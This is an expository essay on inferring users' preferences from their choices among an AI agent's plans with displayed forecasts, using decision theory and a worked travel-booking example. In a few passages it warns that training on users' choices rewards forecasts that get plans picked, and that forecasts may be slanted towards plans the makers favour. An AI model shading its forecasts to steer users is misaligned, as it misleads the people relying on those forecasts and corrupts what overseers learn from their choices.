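# Inferring user preferences from choices among plans with predicted outcomes

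## The choice, the forecast and what is to be inferred

People's choices are the most common evidence of what they want. A commuter who pays extra for a direct train seems to value time or comfort, and an observer who knows the fares can try to work out how much. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference analysis. It is harder when outcomes are uncertain, because people then choose partly on what they expect. Users of AI agents often face such choices. An agent proposes several plans, each a course of action it would carry out if the user picked it, and displays a prediction of what each would bring. The user reads the predictions, believes them to some degree, and picks a plan. To infer the user's preferences from that choice, an observer has to know what the user expected of each plan, and the displayed predictions are only partial evidence of that.

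### Revealed preference

The method dates from 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson tried to free the theory of demand from utility, a quantity that most of his colleagues thought nobody could measure. Beck (2024) describes the later work in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that suitable restrictions on observable choices have the same implications for demand as the older theory of preferences. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to use a finite record of choices to construct a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options a person prefers, so a method meant to avoid utility could be used to calculate it. Samuelson had imagined one person choosing repeatedly at different prices and incomes, but researchers seldom have such records, as Manski (2004) points out in *Measuring Expectations*. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden developed a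 more practical form, which uses one choice from each person in a random sample and adds assumptions about how preferences vary among them.

The textbook case involves no uncertainty. A person picks blueberries over huckleberries, so she likes blueberries more. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, note that economists conclude both that she will pick blueberries again in a similar situation and that anyone who must choose for her should choose blueberries. Both conclusions assume that she knows which berries are which. Beck describes a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which the chooser lacks that knowledge. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it to be avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. The choice is still good evidence that Sam likes avocado, but only to an observer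 who knows about the mistake.

Not everyone accepts that preference and choice can differ. On the view that Beck calls behaviourism, a preference in economics is just a pattern in choices, so there is no separate state of mind for an observer to get wrong. Sam's spoonful is evidence against this view, because a change of belief could change Sam's choice without changing Sam's tastes. A behaviourist can answer that beliefs are part of the circumstances, so that to prefer avocado is to choose it when one believes that it is avocado. Beck, following the philosopher Francesco Guala, objects that this answer gives up the original aim of working from choices alone, and the objection seems right. The dispute matters less in practice than it might, because on either view an observer has to know what Sam believed.

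### Expected utility

When results are uncertain, the standard theory of choice gives each possible outcome a utility and weights it by its probability:

EU(plan) = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

Here p is the probability of an outcome if the user takes the plan, u is the utility of that outcome to the user, and the sum is over all possible outcomes. This sum is the plan's expected utility, and a person who follows the theory picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

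The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations to explain where utility numbers come from. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so its utility is 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The person's preferences determine the relative spacing of the three options, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer.

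The measurement works only because the holidaymaker believes the stated odds. If they thought the draw was rigged and put the chance of Cardiff at 1/2, the same indifference would place Bangkok at 0.5, and an observer who used the official 3/4 would misjudge their tastes.

Manski illustrates this confusion with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts the split or refuses it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (caring only about one's own money, or caring equally about both players' payoffs) with three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Four of the six offer exactly half. With $10 to split, a selfish proposer will offer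 $5 if he believes that the chance of acceptance rises from zero at an offer of nothing to certainty at $5. A fair-minded proposer with the same belief will also offer $5. If the selfish proposer instead believes that an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of acceptance, rising to certainty at $5, his best offer is $2.50.

Economists have mostly avoided this difficulty by assuming that choosers know the consequences of each option or, where the consequences are uncertain, their true probabilities. The second version is called rational expectations. Once p is fixed, only u is unknown, and choices may be enough to infer it. The assumption also makes welfare easy to assess, since people who know what their options will bring and pursue their own good pick what is best for them. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe this as the traditional way of assessing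 well-being, under "the maintained hypothesis of 100 percent rationality". They want to relax the hypothesis, but they still regard inference from choices, with sensible supporting assumptions, as the best scientific approach to well-being so far.

A person can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still be wrong about the world. The axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954 require a person's choices to be consistent with one another but, as Manski stresses, do not restrict what the person believes. People who want the true probabilities must infer them from limited data, just as economists must. Manski's example is young people weighing the returns to further schooling, which labour economists themselves disagree about. If young people ignore their own ability when they forecast their earnings, but a researcher assumes that they take it into account, the researcher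 may wrongly conclude that they do not care about the returns at all.

### Three distributions and two targets

When a user picks a plan, three sets of outcomes and probabilities are involved, and all of them could easily be called "the forecast". The *shown forecast* is what the program displays for each plan. The *user's expectation* is what the user believes when choosing. The *true outcome distribution* is how likely each outcome of the plan actually is. Manski writes Q for the subjective distribution and P for the objective one. A user choosing among an AI agent's plans also has the shown forecast, which a school-leaver thinking about college usually lacks.

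Household saving illustrates the difference between a published forecast, what people expect and what actually happens. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, cite an official projection that health spending in the United States would grow by 7.2 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015. They think many households were probably unaware of this figure, so households may have expected something different, and actual costs could differ from both. An observer who sees a household with low savings cannot tell whether it foresees the costs but cares little about the future, or cares a good deal about the future but underestimates the costs.

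The gaps between these distributions have different causes. The shown forecast differs from the truth when the program predicts badly, or when its makers gain from overstating a plan's merits. The user's expectation differs from the shown forecast when the user distrusts the program, misreads the display or has information that the program lacks. These two errors can cancel. A traveller who is shown a 0.95 chance of arriving on time, but has learnt to discount such figures and believes 0.90, may be exactly right. The gap that can make the choice itself a mistake is the one between the user's expectation and the truth. A single bad result does not establish such a gap, since even a forecast of a 0.95 chance of arriving on time allows for one late arrival in twenty.

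One might want to infer the user's *outcome preferences*, meaning how they rank and weigh outcomes regardless of which plan leads to them. One might also want to infer which plan is the *better plan*, meaning the one that serves those preferences best under the true outcome distribution. The pick is not direct evidence of either, because it reflects how the user ranks the plans as they imagined them. The word "preferences" is ambiguous here. Manski remarks that people who apply expected utility usually use it to mean preferences over outcomes, whereas decision theorists often use it to mean preferences over actions. A user's ranking of plans can change with every new forecast while their ranking of outcomes stays the same.

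Beshears and colleagues draw a related distinction between revealed preferences, the tastes that would rationalise what a person did, and normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They mention workers who put all their retirement savings into their employer's stock. A worker who believes this stock is less risky than a diversified mutual fund may strongly dislike risk, even though the investment taken at face value reveals an appetite for it. Surveys find that workers on average do rate their employer's stock as the less risky of the two.

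To infer outcome preferences from a choice, an observer needs to know what outcomes the user expected, even if the user was wrong. To identify the better plan, the observer needs the outcome preferences and the true outcome distribution, but not the user's expectation. Sometimes a rough idea of the preferences is enough. For example, a cheaper and more punctual plan is better for anyone who values money and punctuality, however they weigh the two. A user who misses the better plan can still give good evidence of their outcome preferences, if the observer knows enough about the mistake. As Köszegi and Rabin write, "Preferences are revealed in behavior, even if they are not implemented by behavior."

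People's choices can differ from their interests because their expectations are wrong, but also because they often do not choose at all. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after hiring, between 25 and 43 per cent of employees had enrolled where they had to opt in, and between 86 and 96 per cent where they had to opt out. Tastes for saving probably did not differ that much. Similarly, when a program carries out a plan because the user did not object, this is weak evidence that the user prefers it. Inferring a preference requires that the user actively chose the plan.

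### The travel example

A travel agent program has to get a traveller to a meeting. It offers a menu of two plans, where a menu is the set of plans from which the user chooses at one time. For each plan, the only outcomes that matter are arriving on time and arriving late.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $180 | $120 |
| Shown chance of arriving on time | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| True chance of arriving on time | 0.90 | 0.85 |

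The traveller values arriving on time rather than late at v dollars, where v = 800. In the formula, utility is measured in dollars. A late arrival has utility 0, a punctual one has utility v, and the price is subtracted. This treats every dollar as worth the same and every late arrival as equally bad, which is crude but keeps the arithmetic short. The program has no access to v, only a record of the prices, its own forecasts and the traveller's choice. When the traveller chooses, neither the traveller nor the program has access to the true chances.

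The table has no row for the traveller's expectation because nobody has recorded it. The traveller may have accepted the displayed 0.95 and 0.80, ignored them in favour of past experience on the route, or settled on something in between. Further experience would not quickly correct a wrong figure. Over twenty trips on plan A, a true on-time chance of 0.90 means two late arrivals on average, while the display implies one, and the traveller could put the difference down to luck.

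### Who needs the inference

An agent program that must choose later plans without asking the user needs to infer v. The next trip will have different fares and probabilities, but an estimate of how much punctuality is worth to the traveller will still apply. A record that the traveller once took plan A does not help when plan A is not on offer.

Because such a program also chooses on the user's behalf, it must further assume that the user would rank the outcomes the same way if someone else chose. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that no choice can confirm this. Someone who always shares when they can may enjoy giving, or may give only to avoid guilt and be happier without the option. Someone who chooses sweets over an apple may be better off if offered only the apple. A designer can make this assumption more readily for train tickets than for gifts or diets.

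If a designer trains a program on users' choices and treats each chosen plan as the better one, the training data will include the users' mistaken expectations, and training will reward whatever forecasts get plans chosen. Economists have met a similar problem in policy design. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes how they increasingly model people's welfare separately from the forces that lead people to make unwise decisions, such as incorrect beliefs. The same separation would let a designer learn from a user's choice without assuming that the chosen plan was better.

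An auditor judging whether users got what they wanted needs to determine which plan was better, and cannot use the user's choice as the standard because that choice is what the audit examines. The auditor needs an estimate of v and records of how often plans like A and B got people there on time. Over a hundred trips on plan A, the observed on-time rate will typically differ from the true 0.90 by about 0.03, so a gap of 0.05 between the displayed and true rates is hard to establish without several hundred trips.

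The agent's designer, the designer who trains on choices and the auditor can all work in the same order. They first settle what a choice can show when the chooser was mistaken. They present the plans next, because a display that users misread or that leaves no record spoils every later step. After that they find out what the user expected, allowing for users who foresee an outcome correctly but mispredict how much they will like it. They can then estimate v, or its counterpart in other settings, from the choices. They still have to guard against forecasts slanted towards the plans the program's makers want users to pick, and check the inferred preferences before letting the program act on them without asking.

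## When a mistaken choice still reveals a preference

Suppose the traveller believes the displayed chances. Plan A then seems to have a 0.15 higher chance of arriving on time than plan B, and it costs $60 more. The traveller takes A if 0.15v exceeds 60, or v is above 400. Under the true chances, A's advantage is only 0.05, so A is the better plan only if 0.05v exceeds 60, or v is above 1,200. This traveller's v is 800, so they take A even though B is the better plan for them.

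| With v = 800 | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility under the shown forecast | 0.95 × 800 − 180 = 580 | 0.80 × 800 − 120 = 520 |
| Expected utility under the true chances | 0.90 × 800 − 180 = 540 | 0.85 × 800 − 120 = 560 |

The traveller picks A, which leaves them $20 worse off on average than B would. An observer who knows that the traveller believed the display can still correctly infer from this mistake that v is above 400. An analyst who assumes that travellers know the true chances will wrongly infer that v is above 1,200. Both reason that someone who believes A has an advantage of g picks it when v exceeds 60/g, and they differ only in the value they use for g.

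The analyst's error carries over to later trips. Suppose a program uses the analyst's figure of 1,200 and finds a $100 upgrade that really raises the chance of arriving on time by 0.10. The program will value the upgrade at $120 or more and buy it, though the upgrade is worth only $80 to this traveller. The error would have done less harm if the traveller had picked B. The informed observer would then infer that v is below 400, and the analyst would infer that it is below 1,200, which is true but less useful.

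From one choice, even the informed observer learns only that v is above 400, not that it is 800. To narrow the range, the observer needs to see more choices at other prices or with other forecasts.

### Working back from the mistake

The travel example illustrates Köszegi and Rabin's general argument that people's choices can reveal their preferences even when those choices fail to satisfy them. They argue that this is possible because people's mistakes are systematic.

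One proposed method has three steps. First, an observer makes just enough assumptions about a person's preferences to infer from her bets how likely she thinks an event is. Often it is enough to assume that she prefers more money to less and has no other interest in the event. The observer then compares the person's beliefs with the objective probabilities. If they differ, either the assumptions are wrong or she is mistaken. Finally, the observer writes a theory of her preferences and mistakes that explains her behaviour in as many other settings as possible. The theory should include circumstances in which people do not make the mistake, because their choices there are the most direct evidence of their preferences.

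Their main example is a fair coin. Before seeing any flips, a person bets as if the chance of tails were 0.5. After six heads in a row she bets as if it were 0.55, and after six tails as if it were 0.45. She appears to believe the gambler's fallacy, that a run of one side makes the other more likely on the next flip. An economist who didn't want to attribute a mistake to her could say that she enjoys betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails. That explanation fits the bets equally well, but it is a strange taste to attribute to anyone, and it doesn't help us understand her other choices.

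The theory that she is mistaken does help. Suppose that after six heads she would rather get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads than the other way round. After six tails she has the opposite preference, and before any flips she is indifferent. Write b and h for the utilities of the two berries. Her choice after six heads means that

0.55b + 0.45h > 0.45b + 0.55h

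which simplifies to 0.10(b − h) > 0, so she likes blueberries more. If she merely enjoyed betting on a change, the same choices would be no evidence about berries.

Someone who knew that the coin was fair would be indifferent between the two arrangements, whichever berry he liked, so an observer would learn nothing from his choice. The mistake makes the choice informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) has a similar example from robotics research, in which a person moves around a grid with a hole and two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the move reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so his move reveals which one is larger.

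Mistaken beliefs can also make coherent preferences look incoherent. Köszegi and Rabin imagine two people, Fiona and Giles, who both value x dollars at √x. Giles always gives heads and tails equal weight. Fiona believes in the gambler's fallacy, so after six heads she gives heads a weight of 0.45 and tails 0.55. After six heads, each can choose either (10, 12), which pays $10 on heads and $12 on tails, or (12.1, 10), which pays $12.10 on heads and $10 on tails.

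| | (10, 12) | (12.1, 10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona | 0.45√10 + 0.55√12 ≈ 3.328 | 0.45√12.1 + 0.55√10 ≈ 3.305 | (10, 12) |
| Giles | 0.5√10 + 0.5√12 ≈ 3.313 | 0.5√12.1 + 0.5√10 ≈ 3.320 | (12.1, 10) |

An observer who assumes that Fiona uses fair odds can cancel the $10 that appears in both bets, and must conclude that she prefers $12 to $12.10. If the observer uses her actual weights instead, her choices fit the same square-root utility as Giles's, and the observer can identify her preferences as confidently as his.

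Knowing the mistake also helps an observer judge which menu would serve a person best. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, someone who believes in the gambler's fallacy has seen a coin land heads three times. She can choose a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, or one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She takes the second, which pays $102.50 on average if the coin is fair. With a fresh coin and slightly smaller bets, she would choose sensibly, taking $120 on heads and $89 on tails for an average of $104.50. She is better off with the fresh coin, but she might choose the first coin because its bets offer more money and she thinks she can predict it. Users who prefer an agent with more confident forecasts could be making the same error.

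### When the inference is sound

Besides knowing what the user expected, the observer has to assume that the user picked the plan that looked best given that expectation. Knowing the expectation approximately may be enough to put a bound on v. Suppose the observer knows only that the traveller's estimate of A's advantage was between 0.05 and 0.15. If the traveller picked A, the observer can infer that v is above 60/0.15 = 400. If the traveller picked B, the observer can infer that v is below 60/0.05 = 1,200.

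An outcome also has to be worth the same to the user however their uncertainty is resolved. Suppose A's only advantage is on snowy days, when its trains run and B's buses do not, and the client also tends to be late on those days. Choosing A then shows that punctuality is worth more than $400 to the user on a snowy day, but not how much it is worth on an ordinary day, so the figure may be a poor guide to the next trip.

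Inferences about beliefs depend on the same condition. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) describes a woman whose paralysed husband may recover within a year. An insurance policy costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover, so buying it means losing $10,000 if he recovers and gaining $90,000 if he does not. She is indifferent between buying it and not. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her odds on recovery must be nine to one, a probability of 0.90. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is then worth twice as much to her, the same indifference implies odds of nine to two, a probability of about 0.82. Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge a similar problem with their method. An investor who owns shares will be poorer if the market falls and will presumably value money more, so her bets on the market partly reflect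 her greater need for money if it falls.

Sometimes the observer only wants to know whether the user picked the better plan. A user with mistaken expectations will still pick it if the errors add the same amount to the expected utility of every plan. Suppose the traveller overrates both plans' chances of arriving on time by 0.05, and so believes 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B. A then looks worth $580 and B $600. Both figures are $40 too high, but the traveller still picks B, the better plan. An analyst who assumes correct expectations also gets the threshold right, because the traveller still believes that A is 0.05 more likely than B to arrive on time.

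Overestimating both plans by the same amount can still lead the traveller to travel when staying at home would be better. Suppose that doing nothing (joining the meeting by phone) is worth $570 to the traveller, who judges this correctly. Both plans appear to be worth at least that much, but neither is. So when the menu includes doing nothing, choosing B over A can be reliable evidence about how the two plans compare, even though travelling at all is a mistake. Equal errors in probability add equal amounts of utility only when the stakes are equal. If B led to a different meeting where punctuality was worth $400, an error of 0.05 would add $40 to A and $20 to B.

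Unequal errors do no harm if they are small enough. To make this precise, scale utility so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Measure the error in the user's expectation for a plan by its total variation distance from the truth, which is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any event. Suppose this distance is at most d for each plan. The true distribution can then be turned into the user's expectation by moving at most d of probability from some outcomes to others. Since no two outcomes differ in utility by more than 1, this changes the plan's expected utility by at most d. If the user prefers A, it follows that

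true EU(A) − true EU(B) ≥ (perceived EU(A) − d) − (perceived EU(B) + d) = perceived gap − 2d

So a perceived gap above 2d guarantees that the user has picked the better plan.

In the travel example, the shown forecast is wrong by 0.05 for each plan, so d = 0.05. Prices are certain and add no error, and the uncertain part of the traveller's utility ranges from $0 to $800. Each plan's expected utility can therefore be wrong by at most 0.05 × $800 = $40, so the chosen plan is guaranteed to be the better one only if the perceived gap is above $80. The perceived gap is $60, and the traveller picks the worse plan. The forecast makes A look $40 better than it is and B $40 worse, so the true gap is $60 − $80 = −$20. These errors are the largest the bound allows, so the bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions.

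The pick shows only that the perceived gap is positive. To learn its size, the program needs evidence of how strongly the traveller preferred A, such as the price of A at which the traveller would switch, which is $240 here.

### Why choices alone are not enough

In each of these inferences, the observer had some evidence about expectations besides the choices. Without such evidence, more choices may not help. Suppose the program keeps the same forecasts over many trips and varies only the price of A, and the traveller takes A whenever it costs less than $120 more than B. The observer learns that the believed advantage of A multiplied by v is 120, but any pair of numbers with that product fits every choice.

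| Believed advantage of A | Value of punctuality (v) | Most the traveller would pay extra for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | $800 | $120 |
| 0.10 | $1,200 | $120 |
| 0.05 | $2,400 | $120 |

Economists call a quantity identified if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Here they determine the product but not v. An analyst who assumes correct expectations will choose the last row and estimate v at three times its real value, and data from more trips will make the analyst more confident without correcting the error. The choice of row also affects which plan is judged better. At the original prices, B is better if v is 800, and A is better if v is 2,400.

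Varying the forecasts may not help either. Someone with v = 800 who believes the displayed differences between plans makes the same choices as someone with v = 1,600 who expects every difference to be half as large as displayed.

Tsakas gives the general form of the problem. A person's choices depend on the probability of each state of the world multiplied by the utility of what she gets in that state. Any other set of probabilities that gives every state some chance can therefore explain the same choices, as long as the utilities are rescaled to keep the products the same. For example, if a state's probability is halved, the utilities in that state are doubled. This is why the woman in the insurance example might put her husband's chance of recovery at 0.90 or at 0.82, and we couldn't tell which from further bets on his recovery.

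The usual remedy is to assume that utility does not vary between states. Choices can show that a description with this property fits a person, but *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that other data are needed to show it is the right one. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes a dilemma between accepting an awkward assumption and going well beyond ordinary choice data. Tsakas looks for an assumption that is easier to defend. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial and has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife cares a great deal whether he recovers, but once that is settled, she presumably does not care which he took. Her bets on which he took, conditional on whether he recovers, therefore reveal her beliefs about the drug without being distorted by what money is worth to her. If she thinks the drug affects his chances,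 her beliefs about his recovery can be derived from these. Choices cannot verify the assumption that she does not care which he took, but few people would dispute it.

The same ambiguity arises outside betting. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Her behaviour fits both explanations, but almost anyone would assume the first because people commonly underestimate how long tasks take. An assistant program that wrongly inferred the second might try to help her finish late.

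Choice data can contain signs of a mistake. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, study people who neglect one effect of their choices, such as a drinker who ignores that drinking will make him drunk. Alcohol gives him 1 unit of utility and being drunk takes away 2. He treats his state of mind as fixed, so drinking always looks better by 1, and he ends up at −1 when he could have had 0. Dalton and Ghosal show that such people can violate a consistency condition that fully rational choosers always meet, and that data from two different settings can sometimes reveal that a person is choosing badly. But the drinker's choices are consistent, even though he makes the same mistake every time. Both results also depend on assuming one kind of neglect.

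### Choosers of unknown rationality

The traveller has wrong beliefs but otherwise chooses sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming that a person chooses sensibly given their beliefs. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). The planner contains all the person's biases and false beliefs. They assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly and only has to work out the reward function.

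Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the person wants. Every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with this planner, so even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour rules none of them out. They also apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, the resulting loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

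Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not overcome this result, although it usually overcomes results of this kind. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and by this measure some absurd explanations are very simple. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* lists three: people are always fully rational, people are always fully anti-rational, and people have no preferences. The program for each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself.

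Another possible explanation reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward. A traveller who likes punctuality and low prices and always picks the best plan behaves exactly like one who likes lateness and high prices and always picks the worst plan. The two explanations are about equally simple. Rohin Shah, the first author of the study with the graduate student, agreed with this point in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020).

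Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example is closer to the problem of mistaken expectations. Alice has a full house and can lose to Bob only if he holds the two remaining tens. The cards make this unlikely, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations, even though the goals are opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could watch what a human Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. Köszegi and Rabin also recommend this kind of evidence, taken from a situation in which the mistake cannot occur.

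The theorem is hard to dispute, but the argument about simplicity is more open to question. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable account of a person must be complicated, because it has to specify many biases and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. One reply is that behaviour is complicated too, and the reasonable account might still be the shortest way to generate it. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it isn't, supported by informal arguments, and this is the weakest part of the paper. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity hardly distinguishes a reasonable account from the same account with both signs reversed.

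A second reply is that people interpret one another successfully all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. For this reason, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, an essay that takes up the poker example, describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

Shah and colleagues tested what a computer could learn with a few such assumptions. They simulated people moving around a grid with various biases, including short-sightedness and overconfidence about probabilities, and trained a neural network to learn how these people planned. Assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks was not enough, because the reversed explanation still fitted. They therefore also assumed either that the person plans nearly optimally or that the observer already knows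 the person's goals in some of the tasks. With these additions, learning the bias could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network modelled planning imprecisely, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that for the foreseeable future designers would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists know about human biases.

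The designer of a travel agent program can easily exclude the reversed explanation, since it is safe to assume that users prefer to be on time and to pay less. But no general assumption that users are sensible can separate the rows of the earlier table. A traveller who thinks A has an advantage of 0.15 and values punctuality at $800 is quite ordinary, and so is one who thinks the advantage is 0.05 and values punctuality at $2,400.

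### Rational choice also needs assumptions

*Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) proves that an analyst cannot avoid such assumptions by treating everyone as fully rational. In the paper, a person's happiness can depend on both the option she picks and the menu she picks it from. A rational person picks the option on each menu that makes her happiest, so her choices only compare options on the same menu. Suppose we add the same large amount to her happiness from every option on one menu. Her choices would not change, but that menu would become the best one for her to face. Any record of choices is therefore compatible with any menu being the best one for her.

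Their extreme example is a person who always picks cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were her only option. Asking her to choose between menus does not reveal this, because she can still get the cake while she is choosing. Envy is a more realistic case. In experiments, most people would rather receive $11 while a stranger gets $25 than have both receive $10. They might still be happier if someone else imposed the equal split, because they dislike coming out behind but would feel worse about hurting a stranger to avoid it.

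Economists normally rule out such cases by assuming that an outcome is equally satisfying whatever other options were available. This is reasonable for a traveller choosing between two tickets, though someone who broods over the option not taken would violate it. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that no record of choices can test the assumption, so an analysis that allows for mistakes is not less scientific merely because it also needs untestable assumptions.

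The same freedom lets a theorist explain any apparent mistake as a rational response to unusual tastes, as with the person who enjoys betting on tails after heads. Choices alone cannot refute such an explanation. Kőszegi and Rabin would judge it by whether it is psychologically plausible and carries over to other settings, which seems the right standard. Other evidence can also help, such as what people say about their beliefs, which Kőszegi and Rabin remark is often more directly observable than their choices. If the traveller says that A seemed 0.15 more likely than B to be on time, and the observer has reason to trust the answer, only the first row of the table remains possible.

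## Presenting plans with simulated outcomes

The display a traveller reads just before picking a plan is usually the best evidence of what they expected. It is poor evidence if they had to guess at something important, because an observer then has to guess what they assumed. Designers should therefore present plans so that users can choose well and others can interpret their choices later.

### Where the idea comes from

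The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of this approach in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He suggested that a powerful AI system that carries out one command at a time could first predict the main results of a command and ask the user to confirm it. If the system had misunderstood the command, the user could still withdraw it. Because the user chooses between one plan and doing nothing, confirming the command shows only that the predicted results looked better to them than leaving things alone.

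Eric Drexler's open agency model divides planning and action among several systems, whereas discussions of AI safety have often assumed a single agent that has its own goals, plans internally and carries out its plans itself. People give a goal to generative models, which draft several different plans. Separate systems compare and criticise the competing drafts to help with the selection. Others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while monitoring systems check the results and prompt revisions. A very capable model could fill any of these roles. Drexler has large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but he also mentions travel planning, where the bounded task is making reservations.

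Drexler argues that people can inspect plans in such a system more easily than a single agent's private plans, because other components have to be able to act on them. He adds that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. But people can understand every step of a plan without knowing how it is likely to turn out. A traveller told to "take the 7.40 and change at the junction" may not know how often people miss the connection. The critics in Drexler's model could supply that information, though he doesn't discuss how to display it.

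The critics can also make choices less informative, because they discard most drafts before the user sees them. If the critics treat punctuality as important to the traveller and discard every cheap, unreliable plan, the traveller cannot show that they would have taken one. A designer who wants to learn from choices should record the discarded plans and show some of them to the user.

### What to put on the menu

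Suppose the display shows only that plan A is a train and a taxi, and plan B is a bus and a short walk. If the traveller picks A, they may have expected it to have a higher chance than B of arriving on time, by 0.15 or by 0.05, or they may just like trains. The display should give the outcomes users are likely to care about, which here are the price and whether they arrive on time.

The presentation should also give probabilities. Suppose a program instead shows the traveller one simulated journey on each plan. If the simulations are independent and follow the program's own forecasts, both journeys will end on time in 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 per cent of cases, and the traveller will see no difference except the price. In another 4 per cent, A will arrive late and B on time. The traveller has to estimate the probabilities from their own experience, and the observer does not know those estimates.

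The options should include doing nothing whenever the user is free to do it. Given the forecast shown, A looks worth $580 to the traveller and B $520. If staying at home and joining the meeting by phone is worth $600 to them, they would rather not travel. Offered only A and B, they will still pick A, and a program that treats this as approval will book a trip they don't want. Doing nothing needs its own forecast, such as how much of the meeting people on the phone tend to miss. The user should also have to select it, since silence is weak evidence of a preference. A choice to stay at home is weaker evidence about v, the value of punctuality, than a choice between A and B, because the traveller may dislike travelling for reasons unrelated to punctuality.

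The traveller's choice from a single menu shows only whether v is above or below some figure, so the program needs several menus, and how they differ matters. In the table below, v is 800 and the traveller believes the forecasts shown.

| Extra price of A | Shown advantage of A in arriving on time | A looks better if v is above | Traveller's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0.15 | $400 | A |
| $40 | 0.10 | $400 | A |
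| $20 | 0.05 | $400 | A |
| $60 | 0.10 | $600 | A |
| $60 | 0.06 | $1,000 | B |

In the top three rows, the price rises in step with punctuality, so the program would learn no more from a hundred such menus than from one. The bottom two rows don't follow this pattern, and they place v between $600 and $1,000. Other attributes shouldn't always vary together either. If the punctual plan is always a train and the cheap one always a bus, a preference for trains will look like a preference for punctuality.

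A program that makes real bookings can't invent fares, but it can look for real plans that break the usual pattern or ask about hypothetical trips. An algorithm can select the menus that would narrow the estimate fastest. The program should not alter its forecasts to create variety, because the traveller is relying on them. When one plan on a menu is both cheaper and more punctual, the choice provides almost no information about v, but a user who picks the other plan has probably misread the display or cares about something missing from it.

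Omitting an attribute from the display can cause large errors in the inferred preferences. Suppose A's fare is refundable and B's is not. The display omits this, but the traveller guesses it and values being able to cancel at $30. They will then pay up to 0.15 × 800 + 30 = $150 more for A. A program that infers v from this limit without accounting for the refund will calculate 150/0.15 = $1,000, which is $200 too high, and will overpay for punctuality on later trips.

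More menus may correct this. Suppose a second menu reduces A's advantage by 0.10, to 0.05. The traveller will now pay up to 0.05 × 800 + 30 = $70 extra, which is $80 less than before. Dividing $80 by 0.10 gives v = $800. At that value, A's advantage explains $40 of the $70, and the remaining $30 is a sign that A has some other attraction.

But this correction works only if the guess stays the same from menu to menu. People often guess quality from price, and a traveller may assume that more expensive tickets are more likely to be refundable. Suppose each extra dollar on A's price adds 20 cents to what the traveller thinks its refund terms are worth. An extra dollar then feels like 80 cents, so they will pay up to $150 for an advantage of 0.15 and up to $50 for an advantage of 0.05. Both limits give v = $1,000. Because every menu gives the same wrong answer, an analyst could not detect the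 error from the choices alone. The designer can prevent it by displaying the refund terms of both plans. Nobody can display everything, so it also helps to ask users occasionally what they assumed.

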